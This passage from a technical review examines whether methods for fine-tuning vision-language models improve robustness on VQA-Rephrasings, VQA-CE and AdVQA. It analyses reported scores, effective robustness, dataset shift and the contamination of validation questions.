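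| Generated pairs | Accuracy on number questions | Estimated contribution to the overall score | Actual change in the overall score | Implied change on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33.74% | +2.5 | +2.06 | −0.6 |
| 4,500 | 35.91% | +2.8 | +2.10 | −0.8 |
| 8,000 | 36.50% | +2.9 | +1.69 | −1.4 |
| 12,000 | 37.77% | +3.0 | +1.47 | −1.8 |

The exact figures depend on the assumed share, but a share of 9.2% would account for the full gain with 4,500 pairs. The last column still trends downward at that lower share. That trend would explain why more generated pairs eventually hurt, since the benefit for counting levels off while the damage to other answers keeps growing.

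The AdVQA gain also fits this explanation. Number questions make up 35.73% of its test set, about three times the share in VQA v2, so recovered counting accuracy could outweigh losses elsewhere even with 51,000 generated pairs. An 18-point increase on number questions alone would produce the entire 6.37-point gain. Khan and colleagues do not break down their AdVQA or VQA-CE scores by question type, so this is a conjecture.

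The generated pairs also seem to help a model retain its ability to count more than they help it learn to count. When the researchers trained BLIP on A-OKVQA without first training it on VQA v2, its accuracy on VQA v2's number questions was 1.42%, and generated pairs raised it to at most 5.05%. When they trained BLIP on VQA v2 first, the same method reached 43.30%.

Testing BLIP after its VQA v2 training but before its A-OKVQA training would check this directly. If it already scored about 68% on VQA-Rephrasings, SelTDA would only have restored the accuracy lost during A-OKVQA training. Khan and colleagues do not report these scores. Preventing such a loss would still be useful to anyone adapting a model to a small dataset, but it would not show that SelTDA can make an ordinary VQA v2 model more robust.

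The results on other kinds of images are similarly hard to interpret. SelTDA increased accuracy on questions about fine art from 31.65% to 38.03%, but the baseline tended to answer "painting" whether or not that was plausible.

### Discarding details of the image and question

Jiang, Liu and Zheng (2022), in *Correlation Information Bottleneck*, change the loss instead of the training data. They argue that a pretrained model's internal representations contain many details irrelevant to a given question, and that the model can learn to associate these details with answers during fine-tuning.

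Their method relies on mutual information, written I(*A*; *B*), which is the amount that knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. For example, a representation that records only whether a photograph contains a racket has at most one bit of information about the photograph. An information bottleneck tries to maximise

I(*Y*; *T*) − β × I(*X*; *T*),

where *X* is the input, *T* is its representation and *Y* is the correct answer. The first term rewards information that helps predict the answer. The second penalises information about the input, and β controls how large the penalty is.

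For a model with two inputs, Jiang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the second term and use it in the loss:

loss = answer loss + β × [ I(*V*; *T*ᵥ) + I(*L*; *T*ₗ) − I(*T*ᵥ; *T*ₗ) + *D* ].

*V* is the image and *L* is the question. *T*ᵥ and *T*ₗ are their representations. The first two terms in the brackets penalise the details that each representation keeps. The third has a minus sign, so training encourages the two representations to share information. *D* measures how different their probability distributions are. The program estimates these terms from samples because it cannot calculate the mutual information exactly. For most models, β is 0.0001.

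This could help with reworded questions, because a representation that drops the difference between "How many dogs are there?" and "What is the number of dogs?" leads to the same answer for both. There is less reason to expect it to help with shortcuts. The tennis rule is nearly always right on the training data, so a compact representation would tend to keep the racket and drop the soccer field in the background.

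Even so, all nine models that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on VQA v2 improved on both VQA-Rephrasings and VQA-CE. They tested two of the nine on AdVQA. Each cell shows the score after ordinary fine-tuning and then with the new loss:

| Model | Rewordings in VQA-Rephrasings | CS(4) | VQA-CE | AdVQA test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER, base | 62.68% → 64.45% | 55.66% → 58.75% | 40.64% → 42.03% | 36.20% → 37.85% |
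| LXMERT | 70.41% → 72.62% | 65.21% → 67.71% | 53.61% → 57.14% | 36.30% → 37.42% |
| ALBEF | 65.66% → 68.00% | 60.14% → 61.72% | 45.39% → 47.87% | not tested |
| BEiT-3, base | 67.36% → 70.01% | 62.93% → 65.92% | 47.15% → 50.38% | not tested |

LXMERT's high scores on the first two tests are unreliable because its pretraining included some VQA v2 validation questions.

Across the nine models, the gains on VQA-CE range from 1.39 to 3.53 points, whereas the best of the seven bias-reduction methods that Dancette and colleagues tested added 0.50 to UpDown. Those methods also lowered accuracy on the easy examples. This method raised it by 1.6 points on average, compared with 2.3 on the counterexamples, so most of the improvement is not specific to shortcuts. Similarly, BEiT-3 gained 2.65 points on reworded questions and 1.87 on the originals. The method narrows both accuracy gaps only slightly.

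Sheng and colleagues measured 27.56% on AdVQA for the base version of UNITER, but Jiang and colleagues' own version scored 36.20% before they applied their method. This difference of 8.64 points is about five times the 1.65-point gain from the method. The two groups used different training data and chose the saved version of the model differently, but neither seems likely to explain such a large difference. The gain is therefore meaningful only relative to Jiang and colleagues' own baseline.

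It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from discarding information. UNITER scored 64.07% on rewordings with only the two terms that penalise detail, 64.11% with only the two that bring the image and question representations closer, and 64.45% with all four. Either pair alone produced most of the gain.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate their search for the best β with accuracy on VQA-Rephrasings. If they chose β from those results, some of the improvement on that test comes from tuning the method to it. They also report only one score per setting, but all nine models improved, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

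### Limiting how far fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning can also make a model less robust by overwriting what it learned in pretraining. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) compared ways to prevent this. They fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a Google vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, on VQA v2. They then tested it on ten datasets: the VQA v2 validation set, six variants of VQA v2 (including all three robustness tests), and three datasets from other sources. Of those three, TextVQA asks about text in images, VizWiz contains users' own photographs, many of poor quality, and OK-VQA requires outside knowledge.

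The main experiments use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small sets of additional weights. The comparison covers these methods:

| Method | How it limits the change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Apart from standard weight decay, it does not |
| Linear probing | Trains only the final layer |
| LP-FT | Trains the final layer first, then the rest |
| WiSE-FT | Averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights |
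| FTP | Sets a maximum distance from the pretrained weights for each layer |
| SPD | Pulls back selected layers and lets the others change freely |

During training, FTP learns the maximum distance, γ, that each layer can move from its pretrained weights. If a layer has moved a distance of 5 and γ is 2, FTP moves it back along the same line until the distance is 2. SPD restricts a layer only when the next training step would work against the layer's movement so far, which suggests that the earlier changes are no longer reducing the loss.

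Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, proposed another method, DiGraP, which changes the direction of each training step instead of limiting the distance. The gradient of the loss, *g*, is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest, so ordinary training moves the opposite way. Let *d* be the difference between a layer's current and pretrained weights. If a step would reduce the loss but move the layer further from its pretrained weights, DiGraP replaces *g* with

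*g* − ω × (*g* · *d* / *d* · *d*) × *d*.

Suppose a layer has two weights, with *d* = (2, 0) and *g* = (−3, 4). Ignoring the step size, ordinary training would change the weights by (3, −4), moving the first one further from its pretrained value. With ω = 1, DiGraP removes that part of the change and leaves (0, −4). With ω = 0.5, the change is (1.5, −4). DiGraP starts with ω at 0 so that the model can first learn the task, then adjusts ω during training. With LoRA, the method measures distance from zero because the additional weights represent the change from the pretrained model.

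The two studies share their baseline results, so one table can show all the methods. The last column is the average for TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA.

| Method | VQA v2 validation | VQA-Rephrasings | VQA-CE | AdVQA | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.42% | 50.10% | 30.68% | 30.46% | 20.10% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.29% | 78.90% | 71.73% | 49.82% | 37.77% |
| Linear probing | 78.24% | 69.61% | 61.66% | 42.90% | 30.23% |
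| LP-FT | 85.97% | 76.49% | 72.73% | 45.68% | 31.23% |
| WiSE-FT | 71.36% | 66.42% | 48.74% | 43.95% | 33.91% |
| FTP | 81.77% | 76.66% | 64.14% | 50.99% | 41.95% |
| SPD | 87.39% | 79.48% | 73.52% | 50.90% | 38.91% |
| DiGraP | 87.40% | 79.29% | 73.63% | 51.41% | 38.77% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on every dataset, by 19 points on AdVQA and 41 on VQA-CE. In image classification, by contrast, fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. Huang and colleagues suggest that VQA fine-tuning is safer because it keeps the structure and loss of pretraining. Part of the improvement probably comes from learning the dataset's style of answer. LLaVA-7B, an older conversational model that they also tested, scored 3.27% on VQA v2 before fine-tuning and 72.49% afterwards, although it could probably answer far more questions than that before fine-tuning.

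The more elaborate methods add much less. The best result is higher than ordinary fine-tuning by 0.58 points on VQA-Rephrasings, 1.90 on VQA-CE and 1.59 on AdVQA. WiSE-FT does worse than ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset, presumably because it averages in the pretrained model, which does badly on this task.

FTP scores 2.24 points lower on VQA-Rephrasings and 7.59 lower on VQA-CE, but 1.17 higher on AdVQA and 4.18 higher on the datasets from other sources, with a gain of 7.04 on TextVQA. VQA-Rephrasings and VQA-CE are closely tied to VQA v2's validation questions, so a model that fits VQA v2 less well also tends to do worse on them. AdVQA has new questions, many of which require reading. A strict limit may preserve reading ability that VQA v2 rarely requires, though Huang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

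LP-FT gains a point on VQA-CE but loses 4.14 points on AdVQA and 2.41 on VQA-Rephrasings. If it had been tested only on VQA-CE, it would have appeared to make the model more robust.

### Whether the gains hold for another model

Both studies repeated part of the comparison with LLaVA-7B, using LoRA and 10% of the VQA v2 data:

| Method | VQA v2 validation | VQA-Rephrasings | VQA-CE | AdVQA | Other sources |
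|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.49% | 63.93% | 45.60% | 40.22% | 28.67% |
| FTP | 67.95% | 61.66% | 43.70% | 39.53% | 26.21% |
| DiGraP | 72.54% | 64.70% | 45.15% | 43.10% | 29.54% |

DiGraP again did better than ordinary fine-tuning on AdVQA and VQA-Rephrasings, but it scored 0.45 points lower on VQA-CE. FTP's advantage on AdVQA and on data from other sources disappeared. In a separate experiment that trained all of PaliGemma's weights on 10% of the data, FTP again did better than ordinary fine-tuning on data from other sources (32.55% versus 26.56%). FTP's benefits may therefore depend on the pretrained model.

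DiGraP's main setting, μ, controls how quickly ω can change. For PaliGemma, Huang and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 and found average accuracy between 62.78% and 63.52% on the nine datasets other than VQA v2, which they take as a sign that the method needs little tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning averages 62.64%, so DiGraP's advantage ranges from 0.14 to 0.88 points depending on μ. The studies report no repeated runs with different random seeds, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

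Two problems also make the scores harder to interpret. First, VQA-CP re-splits the data in VQA v2, so a model fine-tuned on VQA v2 has already trained on many of VQA-CP's test questions. Second, PaliGemma scored 95.80% on VQA v2's validation questions when all its weights were trained on 10% of the data, compared with 86.29% for LoRA with all the training data. Huang and colleagues do not explain why the model trained on less data scored higher, and it may have been trained on some of the validation questions.

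### Measuring the distance between datasets

FRAMES-VQA also assigns each dataset a shift score, a measure of how different its examples look to a model from VQA v2's training examples. The calculation represents each example as a list of numbers, *z*, taken from one of the model's last layers, and finds its Mahalanobis distance from the training data:

distance = √[ (*z* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *m*) ].

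Here *m* is the average of the training examples and *S* is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. If each example is a single number, the distance is how many standard deviations it is from the average. If the training average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the value 16 has a distance of 3. The shift score of a dataset is the average distance of its examples.

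Huang and colleagues calculate separate scores for the image, the question and the two together. The DiGraP study lists the values for the ordinarily fine-tuned PaliGemma:

| Dataset | Image shift | Question shift | Combined shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 validation | 27.84 | 38.70 | 34.81 | 86.29% |
| VQA-Rephrasings | 27.94 | 40.84 | 35.26 | 78.90% |
| VQA-CE | 27.91 | 40.19 | 37.10 | 71.73% |
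| AdVQA | 27.66 | 40.68 | 34.97 | 49.82% |
| OK-VQA | 27.98 | 48.20 | 40.91 | 48.30% |
| TextVQA | 28.93 | 47.10 | 45.72 | 42.08% |
| VizWiz | 32.92 | 46.25 | 45.69 | 22.92% |

Across all ten datasets, the combined shift has a correlation of −0.78 with accuracy, so models tend to do worse on datasets that differ more from the training data. But the three datasets from other sources account for most of this relationship. For VQA v2 and its six variants alone, the same figures give a correlation of −0.05. Without CV-VQA, a small dataset that Huang and colleagues call an outlier, the correlation is −0.47, but this is weak evidence because only six datasets remain.

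The shift measure fails most clearly to predict accuracy on AdVQA. AdVQA's combined shift is almost the same as that of VQA v2's validation set, but accuracy is 36 points lower. This makes sense because an AdVQA question such as "How many ears are visible?" looks much like a VQA v2 question about an ordinary COCO photograph, and the average distance between representations may not reflect how hard the ears are to find.

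In the pretrained PaliGemma, an example's combined shift correlates about equally with its image shift (0.32) and its question shift (0.34). After ordinary fine-tuning, the correlations are 0.29 with the image shift and 0.48 with the question shift. Unusual questions therefore seem to affect the fine-tuned model's combined representation more than unusual images do.

Huang and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that control how much each token draws on the others. In the model with ordinary fine-tuning, attention from question tokens to the question was 1.90 times their attention to the image for examples close to the training data, and 1.42 times for distant ones. They suggest that the model may rely on shortcuts in the wording when a question is familiar. The pattern fits that idea, but attention to a part of the input does not prove that the answer depends on it.

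## Whether higher accuracy on the clean benchmark carries over

Distance from the training data did not predict how well PaliGemma would do on AdVQA. Another possible predictor is accuracy on VQA v2, which researchers report for nearly every VQA model. Ma and colleagues observe that standard VQA methods usually score high on questions like those they trained on and low on others. This does not establish whether the low scores change as the high ones improve.

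### Three different questions

In an invented example, an older model scores 60% on the clean benchmark and 40% on a robustness test, while a newer one scores 70% and 52%. The newer model looks more robust by either measure, since its robustness score is 12 points higher and the gap between its two scores is 18 points instead of 20.

Now suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with 1.5 extra points on the robustness test. A model with 70% clean accuracy should then score 40 + 1.5 × 10 = 55% on it. The newer model scores 3 points less, so it is less robust than its clean accuracy predicts. Researchers who study image classifiers call this difference effective robustness:

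effective robustness = accuracy on the robustness test − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy.

The prediction usually comes from a line fitted to models not specifically designed to be robust. A training method that raises effective robustness does more than improve the model's general ability to answer questions.

### Reworded questions follow clean accuracy closely

VQA-Rephrasings has the best data for this comparison, because several groups have tested models on both the original questions and the rewordings. The next table lists four models that Shah and colleagues tested and seven pretrained models that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way. For question answering, all eleven were trained only on VQA v2's training set. The last column gives the accuracy predicted by a straight line fitted to the eleven models' results.

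| Model | Original questions | Rewordings | Gap | Predicted for rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.08% | 46.87% | 12.21 | 47.2% |
| BUTD | 61.51% | 51.22% | 10.29 | 50.8% |
| Pythia | 64.08% | 54.20% | 9.88 | 54.6% |
| BAN | 64.97% | 55.87% | 9.10 | 55.9% |
| VL-BERT, base | 67.14% | 59.89% | 7.25 | 59.1% |
| ViLBERT | 67.65% | 59.16% | 8.49 | 59.9% |
| VisualBERT | 68.46% | 62.03% | 6.43 | 61.1% |
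| UNITER, base | 70.05% | 62.68% | 7.37 | 63.4% |
| ALBEF | 71.13% | 65.66% | 5.47 | 65.0% |
| mPLUG, base | 71.62% | 65.94% | 5.68 | 65.7% |
| BEiT-3, base | 73.19% | 67.36% | 5.83 | 68.1% |

The line is

accuracy on rewordings = 1.476 × accuracy on original questions − 39.97.

Models that score higher on the original questions also score higher on the rewordings. The correlation is 0.995, and every model is within one point of the fitted line. Each extra point on the original questions comes with about one and a half on the rewordings, so the gap between the two scores shrinks as models improve. The correlation is still 0.97 among the seven pretrained models alone, so the pattern is not just a difference between old and new models.

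Some of this agreement arises because both scores use the same photographs and reference answers. A model that can't recognise a parking meter will fail on every wording of a question about one. The line also cannot continue indefinitely, because above about 84% accuracy it would predict higher accuracy on rewordings than on the original questions.

Within its range, though, the line is useful for checking training methods. Cycle-consistency raised BUTD's accuracy on rewordings by 1.36 points, but it also raised accuracy on the original questions by 0.93 points, for which the line predicts a gain of 1.476 × 0.93 = 1.37 points on rewordings. BUTD's effective robustness therefore did not change. By the same calculation, Pythia's rose by 0.80 points and BAN's fell by 0.61.

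Jiang and colleagues' method, which discards details of the image and question, gives a similar result. It raised accuracy on rewordings by 0.97 to 3.12 points for all seven pretrained models in the table. After subtracting the gains predicted from the improvement on original questions, the remaining differences range from −1.39 to +1.25 points and average +0.10. Accuracy on rewordings therefore rose about as much as it would with any other VQA improvement of that size.

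This calculation uses accuracy, so it leaves out cycle-consistency's larger gains in consensus scores. The method may still help a user who asks the same question in several ways.

### Counterexamples improve with easy examples

For VQA-CE, Dancette and colleagues tested models of different generations under the same conditions. SAN, an older model that divides the photograph into a grid of patches, scores 55.61% on the whole VQA v2 validation set. ViLBERT, which learned from captioned images before training on VQA v2, scores 67.77%, which is 12.16 points higher.

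VQA-CE is part of that validation set, so some of the agreement between the two scores is automatic. If ViLBERT had improved only on the counterexamples, by 12.60 points, its overall accuracy would still have risen by 0.295 × 12.60 = 3.7 points. The easy examples give a better comparison because they do not overlap with the counterexamples. The table adds four of Jiang and colleagues' models, also trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

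| Model | Easy examples | Counterexamples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 68.45% | 26.64% | 41.81 |
| UpDown | 76.69% | 33.91% | 42.78 |
| ViLBERT | 80.50% | 39.24% | 41.26 |
| UNITER, base | 81.75% | 40.64% | 41.11 |
| ALBEF | 83.88% | 45.39% | 38.49 |
| mPLUG, base | 84.07% | 45.74% | 38.33 |
| BEiT-3, base | 84.44% | 47.15% | 37.29 |

From SAN to ViLBERT, accuracy rose by 12.05 points on the easy examples and 12.60 on the counterexamples, so the gain carried over but the gap between the two sets hardly changed. From ViLBERT to BEiT-3, accuracy rose by only 3.94 points on the easy examples and by 7.91 on the counterexamples, and the gap began to shrink.

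The gap in points between the easy examples and the counterexamples has shrunk, but each newer model has recovered a smaller share of the missing credit on the counterexamples than on the easy examples. SAN misses 31.55% of the available credit on the easy examples and 73.36% on the counterexamples. ViLBERT recovers 38% of that missing credit on the easy examples but only 17% on the counterexamples. BEiT-3 then recovers 20% of what ViLBERT still misses on the easy examples and 13% on the counterexamples. The gap in points has shrunk partly because the easy examples have less room for improvement.

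Dancette and colleagues suggest that ViLBERT's advantage may come from pretraining on external data. This is plausible, since a model pretrained on many captions about rackets and soccer fields would rely less on the few examples in VQA v2. But SAN and ViLBERT also differ in architecture and image representation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining.

Results on VQA-CE also show that a model can gain effective robustness by losing overall accuracy. A line through SAN and UpDown predicts that a model with 53.55% overall accuracy will score about 24.8% on the counterexamples. UpDown trained with LMH+CSS has that overall accuracy but scores 34.36%, so its effective robustness is nearly 10 points. However, it scores only 0.45 points higher on the counterexamples than ordinary UpDown, and nearly all of its effective robustness comes from losing 9.97 points of overall accuracy.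 Effective robustness is therefore only informative alongside the raw scores.

### AdVQA and the ten models of 2021

On AdVQA, the relationship appears to run the other way. These are the ten models that Sheng and colleagues tested that use both an image and a question, had no text-recognition program, and were not the copy that workers attacked, in order of clean accuracy:

| Model | VQA v2 test | AdVQA test |
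|---|---|---|
| MMBT | 49.27% | 30.80% |
| ViLBERT | 59.45% | 32.01% |
| ViLT | 62.30% | 31.00% |
| UniT | 64.34% | 32.12% |
| MoViE+MCAN, retrained | 69.81% | 30.02% |
| VisualBERT | 70.40% | 31.96% |
| UNITER, base | 70.67% | 27.56% |
| VILLA, base | 71.17% | 27.55% |
| VILLA, large | 72.02% | 28.59% |
| UNITER, large | 73.58% | 29.66% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.51, so over a range of 24 points on VQA v2, higher clean accuracy did not come with higher accuracy on AdVQA. The validation scores give a similar correlation, −0.55. VisualBERT scores 3.87 points lower on AdVQA's validation questions than on its test questions, while the other nine models score 1.3 to 2.4 points higher.

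These results do not show that improving a model on VQA v2 makes it worse on AdVQA. Even if the ten models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two scores would run from about −0.86 to +0.18, which includes zero. The models are also related. The four with the lowest AdVQA scores are two sizes of UNITER and two sizes of VILLA, which is UNITER with adversarial training. Among the other six models, the correlation is +0.06.

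Within that family, gains on VQA v2 did carry over to AdVQA. The large version of UNITER scores 2.91 points higher than the base version on VQA v2 and 2.10 points higher on AdVQA. For VILLA, the differences are 0.85 and 1.04 points. These comparisons are better evidence than the overall correlation because each is between models with the same design, but there are only two of them.

Differences between laboratories matter even more. On AdVQA, Jiang et al.'s copy of UNITER-base scores 8.64 points higher than Sheng et al.'s, while the ten models span only 4.57 points. Replacing Sheng et al.'s scores for this model with Jiang et al.'s changes the correlation from −0.51 to −0.11.

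The narrow range of scores is a reason for caution. None of the ten models clearly beats always giving the most common answer, so small differences in how often a model answers "no" can affect its score more than real differences in skill. Sheng and colleagues wonder whether UniT scored highest because it had less pretraining on paired images and text, and so picked up fewer of the biases in such data. But UniT leads ViLBERT by only 0.11 points, less than the standard error.

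A better model that shares the attacked model's errors gets no credit for the questions both answer correctly, which further complicates the comparison. Overall, the results from the ten models provide no evidence that gains on the clean benchmark carried over to AdVQA in 2021, and only weak evidence that they did not.

### Models that have seen the validation questions

VQA-CE and most comparisons on VQA-Rephrasings depend on public validation questions. If a model has trained on those questions, its scores no longer measure how it handles unfamiliar material. Researchers commonly train on them for good reasons. Shah and colleagues trained on both the training and validation questions when they reported VQA v2 test scores, but only on the training questions for VQA-Rephrasings. Sheng and colleagues trained their models on all the validation questions except those about COCO's 2017 validation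 photographs. Those models are suitable for testing on AdVQA but would be unsuitable for VQA-CE.

LXMERT, whose pretraining included some of these questions, gives an idea of how much this matters. Jiang and colleagues leave out its accuracy on the original questions in VQA-Rephrasings for that reason, but they report its other scores. The table compares these with the scores of UNITER, a model of similar accuracy on VQA v2's test questions:

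| Test | UNITER, base | LXMERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 test | 71.63% | 72.58% | +0.95 |
| Easy examples | 81.75% | 87.63% | +5.88 |
| VQA-CE | 40.64% | 53.61% | +12.97 |
| Rewordings in VQA-Rephrasings | 62.68% | 70.41% | +7.73 |
| AdVQA test | 36.20% | 36.30% | +0.10 |

LXMERT has a large lead on tests that use validation questions or rewordings of them. The lead nearly disappears on VQA v2's test questions and on AdVQA, neither of which LXMERT was trained on. Jiang and colleagues attribute its strong results on rewordings to its pretraining on question answering. If that were the main reason, the pretraining should also have helped on VQA v2's test questions and AdVQA.

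VL-T5, whose pretraining also included some of these questions, shows the same pattern. It scores 0.23 points below VisualBERT on VQA v2's test questions, but 6.66 points above it on the counterexamples and 6.63 points above it on the easy examples. Remembering answers from pretraining would help on both sets, since a remembered answer is useful whether or not a shortcut would have worked.

Comparing LXMERT's VQA v2 test score with its VQA-CE score would make its effective robustness look high. It would also look robust to rewording, because rewording a question doesn't change the photograph or the answer, both of which were in its training data. This may explain some of the large gain that Jolly and Kapoor found when they gave LXMERT its full pretraining. AdVQA is the least exposed of the three tests to this problem, at least for models trained before its publication.

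### PaliGemma, a more recent model

PaliGemma-3B, from 2024, also has scores on all three tests. Huang and colleagues measured these scores by VQA accuracy with exact matching and do not report the prompt's wording. The table compares them with those of Jiang and colleagues' UNITER.

| Model | VQA v2 validation | VQA-Rephrasings | VQA-CE | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER, base, fine-tuned | 70.05% | 62.68% | 40.64% | 36.73% |

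| PaliGemma-3B, not fine-tuned | 54.42% | 50.10% | 30.68% | 30.46% |
| PaliGemma-3B, fine-tuned | 86.29% | 78.90% | 71.73% | 49.82% |

The columns are not exactly alike. UNITER's first VQA-Rephrasings score covers only the original questions, and its second covers only the rewordings. Huang and colleagues list 162,020 questions for that test, so their scores seem to include the originals. They also list 10,000 questions for AdVQA, the size of its validation set, so the table gives UNITER's validation score to match.

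Fine-tuned PaliGemma scores much higher than the 2021 models on every test. It beats Sheng and colleagues' large version of UNITER by 13.47 points on VQA v2's validation questions and by 17.74 on AdVQA's. Clean accuracy and AdVQA accuracy seem to rise together over a wider range than the ten models covered. Two models cannot establish a trend, and PaliGemma may also gain from making different errors from MoViE+MCAN. But its lead of about 16 points over the rule that gives the most common answer is too large to come from small differences in guessing.

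PaliGemma scores 49.82% on AdVQA, almost 39 points below people, although it beats them on VQA v2. It leads on VQA v2 partly because a model can always give the most popular answer, while annotators who chose a less popular one lower the human average. Still, its AdVQA score is low for a model that appears to have solved the clean benchmark.

Image size may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues used a version of PaliGemma that takes 224 × 224 pixel images. COCO photographs are often 640 × 480, about six times as many pixels, and the people who wrote AdVQA's questions had a magnifier. A brand name or clock face that a person can read may be illegible in the smaller image. A version that takes larger images might do much better on AdVQA and gain less on VQA v2, whose questions are less often about small details.

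On VQA-CE, PaliGemma's gap is smaller than that of earlier models, at about 20 to 23 points, roughly half of ViLBERT's. This is an estimate, because Huang and colleagues do not report accuracy on the easy examples. The three groups of examples make up the whole validation set, so the overall score implies an accuracy between 92% and 95% on the easy ones, whatever PaliGemma scores on the few unmatched ones.

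Before fine-tuning, the same calculation gives a gap of 33 to 35 points. This is surprising if the gap measures reliance on shortcuts from VQA v2's training data, since PaliGemma had not yet been fine-tuned on that data. It could have learned similar shortcuts elsewhere, because rackets and tennis also appear together in captions. But the counterexamples may also be harder for other reasons. For example, few of them are yes/no questions, so a model that has not learned the expected style of answer loses more credit on them. For a model that has learned little from VQA v2, a low score on VQA-CE is therefore weaker evidence of shortcuts than it was for UpDown.

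Fine-tuning raised PaliGemma's accuracy on rewordings by about 28 points, but the gap between its accuracy on the original questions and on the rewordings grew from about 6 points to about 10. BEiT-3's gap is 5.83 points. The estimates for the fine-tuned PaliGemma assume that it scores 86.29% on the original questions. To average 78.90% over all four wordings, it must then score about (4 × 78.90 − 86.29) / 3 = 76.4% on the rewordings.

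One possible reason is that PaliGemma had already seen some of the original questions. Huang and colleagues mention in their DiGraP article that PaliGemma's pretraining included VQA tasks, but this does not establish that it included VQA v2's validation questions. They also used the validation set to choose which saved version of the model to test, but this should raise the score only slightly, because they chose among only a few versions and the set has more than 200,000 questions.

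The version of PaliGemma that scored 95.80% on VQA v2, after training all its weights on 10% of the data, averaged only 60.73% on the six variants of VQA v2, 14.35 points below the LoRA version's average. These results do not clearly show that robustness fell as clean accuracy rose, because Huang and colleagues also sampled 10% of the validation set for this experiment, so the two versions' clean scores come from different sets of questions. The 95.80% is also so high that an error in the clean measurement is more likely than a model that answers ordinary questions nearly perfectly.

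Huang and colleagues did not test any of the large commercial models, but such models have scores on newer tests. In *OpenView* (2025), GPT-5 chose the right option and gave an acceptable reason for 59.74% of the questions, and for 59.57% after a language model had reworded them. This suggests that rewording had little effect on its average accuracy, but the questions are multiple-choice and come from a different benchmark, so the result does not show how GPT-5 would do on VQA-Rephrasings.

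### Starting from a different clean benchmark

VQA-CE and VQA-Rephrasings both derive from VQA v2, so a gain on VQA v2 is more likely to carry over to them. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned PaliGemma on a sample of GQA, a dataset with questions built from annotations of the objects in each photograph and the relations between them. They tested the model on GQA-OOD, a set of GQA questions with unusual answers, and on VQA v2 and its six variants.

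| Fine-tuning on GQA | GQA | GQA-OOD | VQA v2 | Six variants of VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.44% | 29.33% | 54.42% | 45.70% |
| Ordinary | 67.00% | 53.97% | 64.97% | 57.08% |
| Final layer only | 61.70% | 50.32% | 54.27% | 39.64% |
| Final layer, then the rest (LP-FT) | 61.51% | 50.72% | 55.72% | 43.89% |
| Limited distance from pretrained weights (FTP) | 64.97% | 53.15% | 66.40% | 58.38% |

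Every method improved GQA-OOD by about as much as GQA, but gains on the variants of VQA v2 depended on the method. Training only the final layer added 20.26 points on GQA and 20.99 on GQA-OOD, but left VQA v2 almost unchanged and lowered the average score on its variants by 6.06. FTP scored 2.03 points below ordinary fine-tuning on GQA but 1.30 above it on the VQA v2 variants.

GQA-OOD is a selection of questions from GQA, as VQA-CE is from VQA v2. A model that has learned the original benchmark's vocabulary, question types and style of answer therefore has an advantage on the selected questions too. Improvement on either test shows that a gain extends to unusual cases within one benchmark, but it is weaker evidence that the gain extends to questions from another source.

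### When the format hides the gap

All of these comparisons treat a wrong answer as a failure to understand the photograph or the question, but models that write their answers freely are often marked wrong for other reasons. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-7B scored 3.27% on VQA v2 and averaged 3.44% on the six variants, probably because exact matching rejected nearly everything it wrote, so these scores show no robustness gap. After fine-tuning, it scored 72.49% on VQA v2 and 60.07% on the variants, a gap of about 12 points.

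Newer studies use more tolerant scoring. Rosenfeld and colleagues ignore capitalization, trailing full stops and extra spaces when comparing answers. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) has a language model judge whether an answer is equivalent to the reference, and for yes/no questions it requires only that the answer and the reference reach the same conclusion.

A more tolerant scoring rule could change the gap between easy examples and counterexamples as well as the scores themselves. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 80% of the easy examples and 60% of the counterexamples correctly, but exact matching rejects 5% of the correct answers on the easy examples and 30% on the counterexamples, which have fewer yes/no questions. The model would score 76% and 42%, so a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 34 points. Estimating the real effect would require scoring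 the same answers under both rules.
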